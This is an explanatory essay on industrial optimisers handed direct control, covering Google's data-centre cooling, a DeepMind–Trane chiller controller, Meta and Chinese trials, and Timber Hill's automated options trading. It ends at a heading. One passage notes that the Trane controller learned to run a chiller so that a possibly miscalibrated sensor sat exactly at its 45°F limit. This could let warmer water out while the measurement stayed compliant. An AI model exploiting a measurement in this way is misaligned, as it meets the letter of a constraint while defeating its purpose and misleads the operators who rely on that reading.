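# How deployed optimisers moved from recommending actions to taking them

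## From advice to action: how an optimiser works and who decides

An optimiser is software that compares possible actions and picks the one with the best expected result on a stated objective, within stated constraints. Optimisers now run cooling plants, price airline seats, bid for advertising space and dose insulin. Many of them at first only recommended actions, and an engineer, trader or shop manager decided whether to carry them out. The handover is the later change, when somebody let the software act by itself. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, describe one at Google, where software recommended cooling settings in 2016 and its successor was applying them directly by 2018.

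Handing control to an optimiser doesn't require a better algorithm. The calculation can stay the same, and the only difference is that nobody has to approve the result. Whether to hand over control is therefore a separate question from whether the advice is good. It depends on what the person approving the advice contributed and what drawbacks their involvement had.

### The parts of an optimiser

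Every optimiser has an objective, the quantity it minimises or maximises, such as energy used or revenue. It has a range of possible actions, and a predictive model that estimates what would follow from each of them in the current state of affairs. It also has constraints, which the chosen action must satisfy whatever it does for the objective. As a formula:

choose the action a that minimises E[C(a) | s], subject to a ∈ A(s)

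Here s is the current state, such as sensor readings or stock on the shelves, and A(s) is the set of actions that meet the constraints. C(a) is the cost of action a, and E[… | s] is the average of that cost over everything still uncertain, given s. An optimiser that maximises revenue fits the same formula if revenue is treated as a negative cost.

*From Predictive to Prescriptive Analytics* (2014) includes a version of this formula for cases where the action changes what the model predicts. For example, demand depends on price, but a shop's records show demand only at the prices it charged, so the model has to extrapolate for any other price. A search for the lowest predicted cost then favours actions whose cost the model underestimates, and those are likely to be actions that nobody has tried much.

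Constraints most clearly separate an optimiser from a forecast. *Constrained Prescriptive Trees via Column Generation* (2022) makes this point about business software, where an order for stock can overfill the warehouse but a demand forecast has no constraint to violate. According to the paper, decisions based on a powerful but opaque predictive model are hard for a firm to understand and trust. Its method fits a tree of decision rules to the model's estimates, so that people can read the policy before they adopt it.

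It also matters whether a constraint applies to each decision or to a whole sequence. *Chance-constrained selection of sequential intervention strategies from counterfactual estimates* (2026) describes the usual two steps, in which one model estimates the response to each dose of a treatment and an optimisation then allocates doses within a budget. Some earlier methods it reviews cap the expected cost of a single decision, while others cap the total over a sequence. A limit on each decision can still allow a large total change. For example, a price that may rise by no more than 1% at a time can still double in 70 steps, which takes less than six hours at one step every five minutes.

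A constraint inside the optimiser is only as reliable as the optimiser. If a sensor feeds it a false reading, its calculations can satisfy every constraint while its actions violate them in the building. Engineers therefore often add hard limits, which the optimiser cannot exceed because separate software or equipment enforces them.

### Who decides: ten levels and four modes

The standard scale for dividing work between a person and a computer comes from underwater engineering. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed the remote control of undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms, and set out ten levels of automation. Later writers mostly use a shortened version:

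| Level | What the computer does | Mode |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the person decides and acts | None, or shadow mode |
| 2 | Lists all the options | Advisory |
| 3 | Narrows them to a few | Advisory |
| 4 | Suggests one | Advisory |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Advisory |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | Auto-accept |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | Auto-accept or direct control |
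| 8 | Acts, and informs the person if asked | Direct control |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person if its program calls for it | Direct control |
| 10 | Acts, and takes no account of the person | Direct control without override |

Cautious firms start in shadow mode, in which the optimiser computes actions but nobody carries them out, so that engineers can compare them with what people did. In advisory mode, the optimiser recommends and a person decides. Under auto-accept, recommendations take effect without anyone approving each one. In direct control, the optimiser's actions take effect at once, within limits people have set.

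An optimiser goes from recommending actions to taking them between levels 5 and 6, where the default changes. If the operator is away, a level 5 system does nothing, while a level 6 system carries out its actions anyway. From level 6 up, people can still keep an override, which replaces the optimiser's action with another, and a kill switch, which stops its actions altogether, but a system that has either is not at level 10.

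Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, refined the scale by splitting the work into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each function can have its own level of automation. An advisory optimiser already automates most of the job, since software collects the data, runs the predictions and selects the best option. A person only has to approve the choice and carry it out, so handing over these last steps can take as little as changing one setting. Parasuraman and his co-authors also stressed that automation changes people's work as well as replacing some of it. For example, choosing a price, judging a price that software has chosen, and watching a stream of prices for mistakes are three different jobs.

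A single scale does not fully capture how much say an operator has over the outcome. An operator at level 7 who has set tight hard limits may well have more say than one at level 5 who approves hundreds of recommendations a day without reading them.

### When a handover pays

Suppose an optimiser in advisory mode makes recommendations at a steady rate, and suppose that:

- r is the share of its advice that people carry out
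- G is the gain from a piece of good advice, once carried out
- w is the cost of reviewing one recommendation
- p is the chance that a recommendation is harmful
- q is the chance that the reviewer catches a harmful one
- H is the harm if it goes through

In advisory mode, each recommendation is worth about rG − w − p(1−q)H. In direct control, it is worth about G − pH. (Both expressions ignore the tiny share of advice that yields harm instead of G.) Per decision, the handover therefore gains the firm (1−r)G from good advice that people used to leave undone and saves w in review costs, but adds pqH in harm that reviewers used to stop.

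An earlier paper, *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, uses a similar calculation to decide whether a person or a machine should detect failures. It works out expected values from each one's rates of misses and false alarms, the losses from wrong decisions and gains from right ones, and how often failures occur. The handover formula is cruder because its 1−r term counts good advice that a reviewer wrongly rejects together with good advice that nobody got round to.

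Suppose, with invented numbers, that an optimiser makes 288 decisions a day, one every five minutes. People carry out 60% of its advice (r = 0.6), each piece of good advice carried out gains $2, and each review costs $1. One recommendation in 10,000 is harmful, and the reviewer catches half of those (q = 0.5). Handing decisions over to the optimiser gains $0.80 per decision from advice people would have ignored and saves $1 in review, for a total of $1.80, or $518 a day. If a harmful action costs $20,000, the harm that review would have prevented averages $1 per decision, or $288 a day, so the handover is still worthwhile. At $50,000 per harmful action, that harm averages $720 a day, which exceeds the gain. The break-even point is $36,000 per harmful action.

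A firm sees the $518 every day, but a harmful recommendation appears only about once in 35 days. The reviewer stops one about every ten weeks, or once in some 20,000 recommendations. Anyone who watches the reviewer for a month will probably conclude that the reviewer does nothing.

A firm can get r, G and w roughly from its own records, but its values for p, q and H are closer to guesses. To show with 95% confidence that p is below 1 in 10,000, a firm needs about 30,000 decisions with no harmful ones. At 288 decisions a day, that takes 104 days. The calculation also assumes that each decision is an independent test, but decisions made five minutes apart are not independent.

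q is the share of harmful recommendations that people don't carry out for any reason, not only those a reviewer rejects. If busy operators skip 40% of all advice at random, they skip 40% of the harmful advice too, without having noticed anything wrong with it. In that case, the q of 0.5 in the example means that the reviewer stops only one in six of the harmful recommendations that operators don't skip.

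The formula overstates the loss from the handover because it assumes that nothing catches a harmful action once the optimiser is in direct control. In practice, hard limits, alarms and supervisors will catch some share k, which reduces the loss to p(q−k)H. With k = 0.3, the loss in the $50,000 case falls from $720 to $288 a day, and the handover becomes profitable. The result therefore depends heavily on where k comes from.

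### What the sum leaves out

The formula treats harmful actions as separate accidents, but software errors tend to repeat. Imagine that a sensor sticks at six in the evening and every decision until six the next morning is harmful. That is 144 decisions. In direct control all of them take effect unless something else intervenes. In advisory mode, a reviewer with an even chance of spotting each one lets through one on average before catching on, and then stops following the advice. The formula has the reviewer letting through 72, so it counts only about half of what the handover really costs that night. (If the reviewer can't recognise this kind of fault at all, a second look won't help, and repetition gives no such advantage.)

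An average also leaves out when the harm occurs. At $50,000 each, 144 harmful actions cost $7.2 million. At the example's error rate, that many would normally take almost fourteen years to accumulate. A firm might absorb the cost over that period but might not survive it in one night. The harm per action may not stay constant either, since a long run of small errors in one direction can do damage that no single error could.

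The other omission is harm to people outside the firm, because a firm doing this sum will count in H only what it expects to pay itself. Suppose a harmful action does $50,000 of damage, of which the firm bears $20,000 and its customers or neighbours bear the rest. The handover then earns the firm $230 a day but leaves everyone, including the firm, $202 a day worse off in total. The same problem affects G. If the optimiser gains its $2 by charging a customer $2 more, it has only moved money from the customer to the firm. Better software would not correct this, because the optimiser is already doing well on the objective it has.

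### Why supervisors lose the ability to step in

In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) gave reasons to expect that a human supervisor can supply little of k, and less as time goes on. She wrote about industrial process plants, where automatic controls ran the process and an operator stood by to take over if they failed.

She noted that an experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly and with very few actions, while a novice overshoots and corrects, making the output swing around the target. The difference lies largely in fine judgements of how much to adjust and when, and those fade without use. An expert who has spent long enough watching an automatic system may therefore have become a novice again. Worse, operators usually have to take over when something has gone wrong, and the job then requires more skill than usual.

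Knowledge also fades, because people recall what they use often and learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her time relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. Even a skilled supervisor lacks up-to-date knowledge of what the plant is doing. Manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for this, whereas a supervisor who has to act quickly has only minimal information.

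Bainbridge called monitoring the computer for errors "an impossible task" for a human supervisor. She cited laboratory studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when little happened. Requiring supervisors to keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A person also can't check the calculation in real time, because the computer weighs more factors and works faster. The supervisor can only judge whether the result looks acceptable, and if the firm installed the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough, that judgement is a strange test of its results.

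Her paper is a short review, and its evidence on manual skill comes from people steering physical processes. Applying it to someone who supervises prices or orders is an inference, though the points about knowledge and attention seem to carry over well enough. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described the same pattern in a growing class of jobs with "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do". *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?* (Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues, 2012) identified where the ironies persist, using case studies from three fields that rely on critical technology.

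Bainbridge saw problems with advisory mode. She thought a computer should not give instructions to a person who merely passes them on, since it could operate a more reliable device instead. People following advice react more slowly than people working from their own plan, and they get no practice in thinking the problem through. She also cited a study in which computer aid made performance worse because the operators still made the decisions themselves and had to check the computer as well.

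The reviewing skill that q depends on starts to decline in advisory mode, before any handover. Once reviewers approve everything, r is 1 and q is 0, and the formula favours a handover because review adds expense and no benefit. A firm that later brings its reviewers back should not expect the q it once measured.

Each of Bainbridge's remedies has a drawback. Operators could control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on simulators if that isn't feasible. Where stopping is simple and cheap, the system should shut itself down. Where a failure unfolds within seconds, the response has to be automatic, and if no reliable response exists and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the process. Automatic systems should also fail obviously, because a controller that compensates for a developing fault can hide it until it is beyond control. If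 people must monitor the computer's decisions in detail, the computer has to use methods, and work at a speed, that they can follow, even if this makes it less efficient. The systems that fail least often may need the most spending on operator training, because their operators get the least practice on the job.

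## Google's data-centre cooling

The servers in a data centre give off heat, and removing it takes a lot of electricity. The usual measure of this overhead is power usage effectiveness (PUE), a building's total energy use divided by the energy its computing equipment uses. At a PUE of 1.12, the building spends 12 units on cooling and other overheads for every 100 that go to the computers. Google's average fell from 1.21 in 2008 to 1.12 in 2013 as its engineers adopted the well-known improvements, after which gains slowed. Gao reported these figures in *Machine Learning Applications for Data Center Optimization* and suggested looking for new savings in the millions of sensor readings that a large data centre collects every day and rarely uses for anything except monitoring.

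### A model that only predicted

Jim Gao, an engineer on Google's data-centre team, started the work as a "20 percent project", Google's term for work outside an employee's official job (Kava, 2014, *Better data centers through machine learning*).

Gao trained a neural network, a flexible formula that a computer fits to examples, on about two years of records taken every five minutes. Its 19 inputs included the weather, the server load, the number of pumps, chillers and cooling towers running, and the temperatures that operators had set. It predicted the PUE with an average error of 0.004. That is 0.4% of a PUE of 1.1, so Kava called the model 99.6% accurate. The percentage makes the error look small, because only 0.1 of that PUE is overhead, and 0.004 is 4% of the overhead. Gao also shuffled the records before setting some aside for testing. Most test records therefore had a nearly identical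 record, taken five minutes earlier or later, in the training data, which made the test easier than predicting a month the model had never seen.

Operators used the model to simulate changes before making them in the building. In one case, it predicted that raising two water temperature settings by 3°F would lower the PUE by about 0.005. Three weeks of operation confirmed this for periods when the cooling towers worked alone, but there was no such gain when the chillers were also running. In another case, electrical work forced a site to move about 40% of its server traffic elsewhere for several days. The team used simulations and local expertise to choose new settings, which lowered the PUE by about 0.02 compared with the previous ones. The model also helped reveal that gas meters were reporting in the wrong units, because the actual PUE was well above the predicted one.

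People still made the decisions, and Gao thought they should. He warned that the model might be less accurate in conditions for which it had little data, and left analysts and operators to judge its predictions.

### The 2016 recommendations

Researchers from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, then joined the project, and their additions turned the software into an optimiser. *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) describes three groups of networks. One predicted the average future PUE, and the other two predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour to check that a recommended action would stay within the site's operating limits.

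The researchers tested the system on a live data centre by turning its recommendations on and off. The data centre used 40% less energy for cooling while the recommendations were on, and it reached its lowest PUE ever. Evans and Gao put the reduction in PUE overhead at 15%, which is smaller because cooling is only part of that overhead.

Later accounts have inflated these results. Data Centre Magazine (2026) attributes the 40% to Google's whole global fleet and turns the 15% into an improvement in overall PUE. The second claim can't be right, because taking 15% off a PUE of 1.12 would give 0.95, and a building cannot use less energy than the computers inside it. Taking 15% off the overhead would lower the PUE to about 1.10 and the building's total energy use by only 1.6%, though that is still a lot of electricity at Google's scale.

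### Why the operators wanted a handover

The operators prompted the change to direct control. Gamble and Gao report that they told the developers the recommendations had taught them some new practices but took too much effort and supervision to carry out, and asked whether the software could achieve similar savings without manual work. Their complaint was about w in the handover formula, the effort of reviewing and carrying out each recommendation, and nobody claimed that human review was making the results worse.

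One new practice was to spread the cooling load over more equipment. This saves power because the power a fan needs rises with roughly the cube of its speed. Two cooling towers with fans at half speed can move about as much air as one at full speed, for about a quarter of the power. Advice like this is valuable even without automation, because operators can learn the principle once and apply it themselves. The remaining savings came from adjusting many settings as the weather and load changed, and the labour this required was the obstacle.

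By August 2018, when Google announced the change, the optimiser was controlling cooling directly in several data centres. Every five minutes it takes a snapshot of the cooling system from thousands of sensors. Neural networks predict how different combinations of actions would affect future energy use, and the optimiser selects the combination that would use the least energy within the safety constraints. It runs in the cloud and sends instructions to the data centre, where the local control system checks them before carrying them out. Vetting and entering a new set of instructions every five minutes would take nearly all of a person's time.

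Gamble and Gao list eight safeguards:

- **Uncertainty estimates.** The optimiser calculates its confidence in each possible action and discards those with low confidence.
- **Two-layer verification.** It checks its choice against constraints that the operators have defined, and the local control system then checks the instructions against its own.
- **Continuous monitoring** for violations of the safety constraints.
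- **Automatic failover** to a neutral state if a violation occurs.
- **Smooth transfer** during a failover, to prevent sudden changes to the system.
- **Constant communication** between the cloud software and the physical plant.
- **Backup rules**, the conventional automatic controls, which take over if the optimiser stops.
- **Human override**, which is always available and takes precedence over the optimiser.

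None of these safeguards replaces having an operator review each recommendation before it takes effect. The local check comes closest, because it can block an instruction that breaks a written constraint, but it cannot recognise one that satisfies the constraints and would still look odd to an experienced engineer.

The backup rules partly address Bainbridge's worry that supervisors lose the skill to take over. An operator who distrusts the optimiser doesn't have to run the plant by hand, because leaving AI control returns the plant to the automatic rules that ran it before. The operator or the monitoring still has to detect that something is wrong, but the operator then needs much less skill than in the plants Bainbridge described.

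### Why 30% and 40% are not comparable

Gamble and Gao report average energy savings of around 30% under direct control. The earlier figure was 40%, but the difference doesn't show that the handover reduced the savings by a quarter.

The main reason is that the developers narrowed the range in which the optimiser could operate. They accepted smaller savings for the sake of safety and reliability, and planned to widen the range as the technology matured. In the notation of the opening section, they shrank A(s), the set of permitted actions. Shrinking this set cannot lower the minimum predicted cost and may raise it. A narrower range also tends to keep the optimiser close to conditions for which it has data, where its predictions are more reliable.

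The two figures also measure different things. The 40% is a reduction in cooling energy during tests at one site. The 30% is an improvement in the energy used per ton of cooling (a ton is a rate of heat removal, about 3.5 kW), compared with a historical baseline from before AI control. Only the first measure includes savings from reducing the amount of cooling a building needs.

The improvement under direct control rose from 12% at launch to about 30% nine months later. Gamble and Gao credit the growth in training data, from roughly 12 million examples to over 80 million. That is plausible, but the improvement was measured against past performance, so it could also reflect anything else that changed in the meantime, and they describe no adjustment for weather. Google's announcement also includes no comparison that would isolate the effect of the handover, which would require running the same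 optimiser on the same site and over the same operating range, with people carrying out its advice on some days and direct control on others.

### Inside a controller of this kind

Google has published few technical details of its own system, but a closely related one is better documented. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes a controller that DeepMind and Google tested with Trane, a supplier of building management systems. The controller ran the chiller plant, which cools the water circulating through a large building. Chillers take heat out of this water, cooling towers release the heat outdoors, and pumps move the water. Normally, fixed rules determine which machines run and at what settings.

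Each decision takes the controller through these steps:

1. It reads 50 measurements, such as temperatures, flow rates and which machines are on.
2. It generates up to 100,000 candidate actions. Each is a combination of 12 settings, such as water temperatures and the number of pumps running. Most candidates are close to the current settings, with a few further away, and all of them satisfy the constraints on the settings themselves.
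3. Ten neural networks each predict what every candidate would do over the next 15 minutes, both to energy use and to 24 readings that must stay within bounds. The networks have the same design but start from different random values and see the data in a different order, so they disagree most where the data tell them least.
4. It removes the candidates that look too likely to push a reading out of bounds.
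5. It usually picks the remaining candidate with the best energy score and sends it to the building's own control system, which runs safety checks and may modify it.

The controller uses the disagreement between networks as a measure of risk in both of the last two steps. Write μ for the average of the ten predictions and σ for their standard deviation, a measure of their spread. For a reading with an upper bound u, a candidate survives only if

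μ(reading) + σ(reading) ≤ u

and the controller then picks the survivor with the lowest value of

μ(energy) + σ(energy).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the water must not exceed 45°F. Candidate A has an average prediction of 44.5°F and a spread of 0.3, which add up to a score of 44.8, so the controller keeps it. Candidate B has a lower prediction of 44.2°F but a spread of 1.0, so it scores 45.2 and the controller removes it. Energy is scored the same way, so a predicted 300 kW with a spread of 5 (305) ranks ahead of a predicted 295 kW with a spread of 15 (310).

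In 5% of decisions, the controller explores by subtracting the energy spread instead of adding it, which favours actions with uncertain effects that might turn out well. In the example, the 295 kW option becomes the more likely choice. Exploration uses some extra energy at the time but produces data that cautious choices never would, and the developers retrained the networks every day on all the data collected so far. An exploratory action still has to pass the constraint filter.

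The filter is fairly permissive. If prediction errors followed a bell curve with the estimated spread, an action at the limit of what the filter allows would break the bound about one time in six. Luo and colleagues treated the two kinds of constraint differently for this reason. The controller could always obey constraints on its own settings, but it depended on predictions to meet constraints on future readings. The building managers tolerated small violations of the constraints on future readings.

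The developers wrote rules, based on engineering knowledge and past data, to choose the number of chillers instead of leaving that decision to the networks. Chillers must not switch on and off more than once every two hours, and a model that predicts 15 minutes ahead can't account for that limit.

### Two live tests

The developers tested the controller for three months at each of two sites, a university campus and a commercial building with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. The controller and Trane's rules ran the plant on alternate days, so that both faced similar weather and weekly patterns of demand. In their analysis, the developers left out the two hours after each switch, when the previous controller was still affecting the plant. They compared only hours with similar outdoor temperature and cooling load, then averaged the differences, weighting each combination of temperature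 and load by the time the plant had spent in it.

The savings were 9% at one site and 13% at the other. This is better evidence than a comparison with historical data, and the rules were a fairly strong baseline because engineers had tuned them before the tests. Luo and colleagues reasonably expect larger savings at an average plant. Both figures are well below Google's 30%, but the buildings and baselines differ, so the gap doesn't show that Google's figure is inflated. However, the 30% has not been checked in a published test of the same kind.

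Savings shrank when the weather was hot and the load high. The developers attributed this to the machines running close to capacity, which left fewer choices. At low load, a controller can choose how to share the work between machines. For example, one chiller in the plant used less power than two at 200 tons of cooling, but more at 800 tons.

This pattern also affects the headline figures of 9% and 13%. A time-weighted average counts an hour of low load as much as an hour of high load, although the plant uses far less energy at low load. If a plant spends half its hours at 100 kW, where the controller saves 16%, and half at 300 kW, where it saves 4%, the time-weighted average saving is 10%, but total energy use falls by only 7%. If the headline figures are averages of percentages, as the developers' charts suggest, the reduction in total energy was probably somewhat smaller.

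Savings also grew during the tests. The developers suggest better models, software fixes and cooler autumn weather as possible reasons, but the tests can't separate their effects.

### What made the controller hard to build

Early versions of the model made predictions that barely depended on the controller's actions. They had learned from less than a year of records in which fixed rules ran the plant and many settings never changed, so they could predict well from the weather and load alone. A controller cannot use such a model to choose between actions, however accurate its predictions, because the model predicts the same result for each one.

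Ordinary accuracy scores did not reveal this fault. To find it, the developers listed a few dozen relationships known from engineering and past data, such as the waste from running too many chillers at low load. They then changed one setting at a time and checked whether the prediction moved as expected. To repair the model, they kept only the most important inputs and stopped training it on records from the fixed rules, even though there were about ten times as many of these as there were from the controller. They also accepted lower ordinary accuracy so that the model would respond correctly to actions. The 99.6% accuracy of Gao's model was therefore weak evidence that it could give good advice, much weaker than his field tests of particular changes.

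The next problem was specifying the constraints. The controller had to respect 59 constraints on its actions and 24 on the readings that followed. Luo and colleagues found that a facility manager could easily tell whether a given situation was acceptable but struggled to list every unacceptable one in advance, particularly in mathematical form, because no manager had needed to do so before. The list was the best that everyone involved could produce, but it contained mistakes. Sometimes the constraints conflicted and left no permitted action, so the controller returned control to the fixed rules. In other cases the developers noticed that the fixed rules were taking sensible actions that the controller's constraints prohibited, and they worked with Trane to relax those constraints.

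Both of these symptoms come from constraints that are too tight. If a constraint is missing or too loose, neither symptom appears, because the controller keeps finding permitted actions. It may even save more energy, until it does something that nobody thought to forbid. Fixing constraints as problems come up therefore tends to loosen them over time, and the developers report finding many more needless restrictions than gaps. There may have been few gaps, or gaps may be harder to see.

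Sensors also drifted. In one case, the sensor inside a chiller read 2°F higher than the one on the main supply pipe, whose reading had to stay at or below 45°F. The controller learned to set the chiller to 47°F, which brought the main reading to exactly 45°F. Luo and colleagues present this as a useful skill, which it was if the chiller's sensor was the faulty one. But if the main sensor was reading low, the controller had learned to send out water 2°F warmer than the limit while the measured temperature stayed within it. Recalibrating a sensor can also undo what the model has learned, because the readings shift suddenly.

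The fixed rules ran the plant by default, and an operator had to flip a switch to enable AI control. Control returned to the rules automatically if the AI controller violated a constraint by more than a tolerated amount or produced no action. Either the developers or Trane could also disable it by hand, but Trane then had to flip the switch again to restart it. The tests alternated daily between the two controllers, so the fallback rules ran the plant every other day.

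### Whether Google's system is reinforcement learning

Many accounts say that Google's system uses reinforcement learning, in which software learns from the results of its own actions which choices work best over time. ITPro's *Google hands over data centre cooling controls to AI*, for example, describes it as learning by trial and error. Gamble and Gao never use the term "reinforcement learning". They describe networks that predict and an optimiser that selects, which also fits predictive control, an older approach in which a controller uses a model to predict the results of possible actions and picks the best one.

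Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, accepts the Trane tests as reinforcement learning but declines to count Google's data centres without a public primary source that settles the question. Luo and colleagues, who had inside knowledge, call their core reinforcement-learning algorithm "similar" to the one that controls Google's cooling. The reinforcement-learning label is therefore probably fair for Google's system, though "similar" could allow for large differences.

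The boundary between predictive control and reinforcement learning is blurred. *Data center cooling using model-predictive control* (Lazic, Boutilier and colleagues, 2018) has that title, but its abstract describes the work as reinforcement learning. The Trane controller predicts energy use over only 15 minutes and then searches for the best action, which is close to predictive control.

For oversight, it is more useful to know whether the software experiments on a live plant. The Trane controller experimented in one decision out of twenty. Google's system discards low-confidence actions, which suggests caution, but its developers don't say whether it ever takes such actions in order to learn.

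### Later systems at Meta and in China

In 2021, Meta started a pilot in which software directly controls how much air the fans supply to a data centre. Meta's existing data centres mostly use outdoor air, which they cool by evaporating water when necessary, so moving less air saves both electricity and water. Meta reports that in one pilot region, the supply fans used 20% less energy and water use fell by 4%, on average. It has since begun to extend the system to other existing data centres. Meta mentions no earlier period in which the software only gave advice.

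Meta trained its software in a physics-based simulator of the building, and so avoided experiments on the real one. The simulator can also produce conditions that the historical records don't contain, which addresses the Trane developers' problem with unvarying data. Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* that the gap between simulation and reality makes controllers trained this way hard to use in real data centres. Meta's pilot counts against the stronger versions of that claim, although few companies have Meta's resources for building an accurate simulator.

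Zhan and colleagues trained a controller entirely on past records from the data centre, then ran it for over 2,000 hours in two server rooms of a commercial site in China during 2024. It set the fan speed and cold-water valve of each air-cooling unit it controlled. The site's operator first allowed it to run only 4 of the 11 units in a room, then 6, and eventually all of them. This gradual handover is a useful alternative to advisory mode because the software's actions take effect while conventional controllers on the other units limit the damage a mistake can do.

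The trial produced savings of 14% to 21% with no violations of the temperature limits, but both results need some care. The savings are reductions in the air-cooling units' energy use relative to that of the servers. The controller tended to slow the fans and open the water valves slightly wider, which shifts some of the work to chillers elsewhere in the building, and the measure excludes the chillers' energy. The researchers acknowledge that wider valves can raise energy use on the water side, though only marginally. The largest savings come from comparing autumn runs with a few hours of conventional control in May. A fairer comparison, which ran each controller for two weeks, one after the other, also favoured the software.

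The system had no safety violations in 2,000 hours, but at 95% confidence that is compatible with a true rate of about one violation every four weeks. Ruling out that rate would require a longer run that includes unusual conditions.

The savings in this trial grew with server load, the opposite of the Trane result. The two results are compatible because the systems control different equipment. In the Chinese server rooms, conventional control used nearly the same amount of cooling energy per unit of server energy at any load, while the new controller became more efficient as the load rose. At Trane's sites, the capacity of the chiller plant limited the savings.

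Zhan and colleagues also built a small test room with 22 servers, where they could tolerate failures. Some competing algorithms used less energy there but let the air get too warm. Low energy use is therefore not a good reason to choose a cooling controller unless the figure comes with a record of the temperatures.

### The record so far, and what operators trust

All the savings described here are the developers' own results. Google and Meta measured their own systems, Trane helped to run the tests on its customers' plants, and the company Global Data Solutions part-funded the Chinese trial and employs some of its authors. Rawat is independent, but his summary of the Trane tests restates the developers' figures. None of these accounts mentions an accident, but this is only mildly reassuring because companies choose what they publish about their own data centres and would be reluctant to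 publicise a serious overheating incident.

The wider industry looks less enthusiastic than the developers. *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) covered more than 800 owners and operators in April and May 2026. Their expectations of AI's benefits for operations had declined slightly since the previous year. They trusted AI most for lower-risk uses, such as analysing sensor data and predicting which equipment will need maintenance, where the software can inform a decision without carrying it out.

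The operators in the survey arguably have more to gain from better control than Google does. Their average PUE was 1.52, only slightly below the 1.58 recorded in 2018. At that level, a 15% cut in overhead, if possible, would lower total energy use by about 5%, compared with 1.6% at a PUE of 1.12. Donnellan and colleagues attribute most of the recent improvement to new buildings, while many older ones would need costly upgrades to make large gains. Old equipment may also be harder to connect to an optimiser.

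The share of operators who named reduced human error as a potential benefit of AI fell from 51% in 2025 to 40% in 2026, according to Uptime Institute's *Preventing skill decay as AI use expands* (2026). Uptime also warns that AI tools could erode the skills of staff who use them. In the Trane tests, the skill that mattered most was knowing the plant well enough to write 83 constraints and spot the wrong ones. Backup rules can run a cooling plant when the optimiser stops, but they can't revise the constraints when the equipment changes.

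## Options trading: from printed price sheets to automatic orders

An option is the right, but not the obligation, to buy or sell something at a fixed price (the strike price) up to a set date. A call is a right to buy and a put is a right to sell. On its last day, a call on a share with a strike price of $50 is worth $6 if the share trades at $56, and nothing if it trades below $50. The buyer pays for this right in advance, and it is hard to know how much the right is worth.

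Thomas Peterffy, a Hungarian-born programmer, used his own computer to work out what options were worth before he started trading them on the American Stock Exchange (Amex) in 1977. His firm, later called Timber Hill, was a market maker: it offered both to buy and to sell the same options, and earned the difference between the two prices. Within ten years it went from using printed price lists to placing orders automatically. The exchanges delayed this change, whereas at Google the developers decided when their software was ready to act.

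### What the model computed

Peterffy told The Motley Fool that an option's fair price is the one at which somebody who bought and sold at random, hundreds of thousands of times, would break even. For a call, ignoring interest, that is the average payoff:

fair price = E[max(S − K, 0)]

Here S is the share price on the last day and K is the strike price. Suppose a share now at $50 has a one in four chance of ending the month at $44, a one in four chance of ending at $56, and otherwise stays at $50. A call with a strike price of $50 then pays $6 a quarter of the time, so its fair price is $1.50. If the two extremes are $38 and $62 instead, the fair price doubles to $3, although the average share price is still $50. The fair price depends on how much the share is likely to move, which somebody has to estimate. Peterffy (2022) described his model as a generalised solution of the Black-Scholes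 formula, now the standard way to price options, though he didn't know about the formula at the time.

A market maker bids slightly below the fair price and offers slightly above it. If the fair price is $1.50, buying at $1.45 and selling at $1.55 earns five cents a share on average. Competitors who are unsure of the fair price need a wider gap to be safe, so Peterffy could undercut them and still expect a profit.

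### From sheets to screens

At first the computer only supplied prices. Every morning Peterffy went to the exchange with a printed sheet listing fair option prices for various share prices, and walked from crowd to crowd looking for good trades. He decided himself what to trade, how much and when.

Peterffy then hired other traders, supplied the prices and the capital, and let them keep 30% of any profit while he bore any losses. If one trader made $100,000 and another lost $100,000, the firm lost $30,000. He says he ended up making nothing, and gives this as his reason for computerising the process, though a different contract might also have helped.

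By about 1982 the firm's computer was reading live prices from the exchange's ticker and searching for pairs of options whose prices were inconsistent. Staff telephoned the trades to employees on the floor, who took them to the specialist, the dealer in charge of trading in that option. Peterffy told Sosnick (2022), in *You Mean You Don't Have to Know Anything to Do This?*, that these employees took a two-week course and didn't need to understand the trades. He won a $10,000 bet by employing the film director Melvin Van Peebles in the job for a year. The employees did give the firm access to the specialists, and Peterffy hired young women because he expected specialists to pay attention to them.

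This was nominally advisory mode because a person carried out every trade, but nobody on the floor was equipped to refuse a bad one. Bainbridge thought a device should do the job of a person who only relays instructions, and Timber Hill would have used one if the exchanges had allowed it.

The firm's handheld computers, introduced in 1983, gave some of the choice back to the traders. According to Interactive Brokers, the company that grew out of Timber Hill, each device tracked the trader's positions and continually repriced the options on one stock, while competitors used sheets updated once or twice a day. In 1985 the firm began pricing centrally for every exchange where it traded, and showed its bids and offers on screens with coloured strips. The New York Stock Exchange allowed computers only in booths up to 30 feet from the trading crowd, so staff flashed the numbers across in coloured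 lights, as Institutional Investor's *A Breed Apart* recounts. Peterffy told his traders to buy as much as they could at the bid and sell as much as they could at the offer, so their remaining job was to find somebody to trade with.

Accounts disagree about when this became automatic trading, mostly because they define "automatic" differently. SIFMA's *Thomas Peterffy*, a biography from the securities industry's trade association, dates an automated trading system to 1982 and a fully automated market maker to 1986. Interactive Brokers dates full automation to 1987. Peterffy says the 1986 system generated bids and offers for every listed option, but people still had to take them to the trading floors. He says no American options exchange let his software trade without a person in between until 2000. Interactive Brokers' history also calls the 1987 system the first automated trader on Wall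 Street, but that claim needs independent confirmation.

### The keyboard rule

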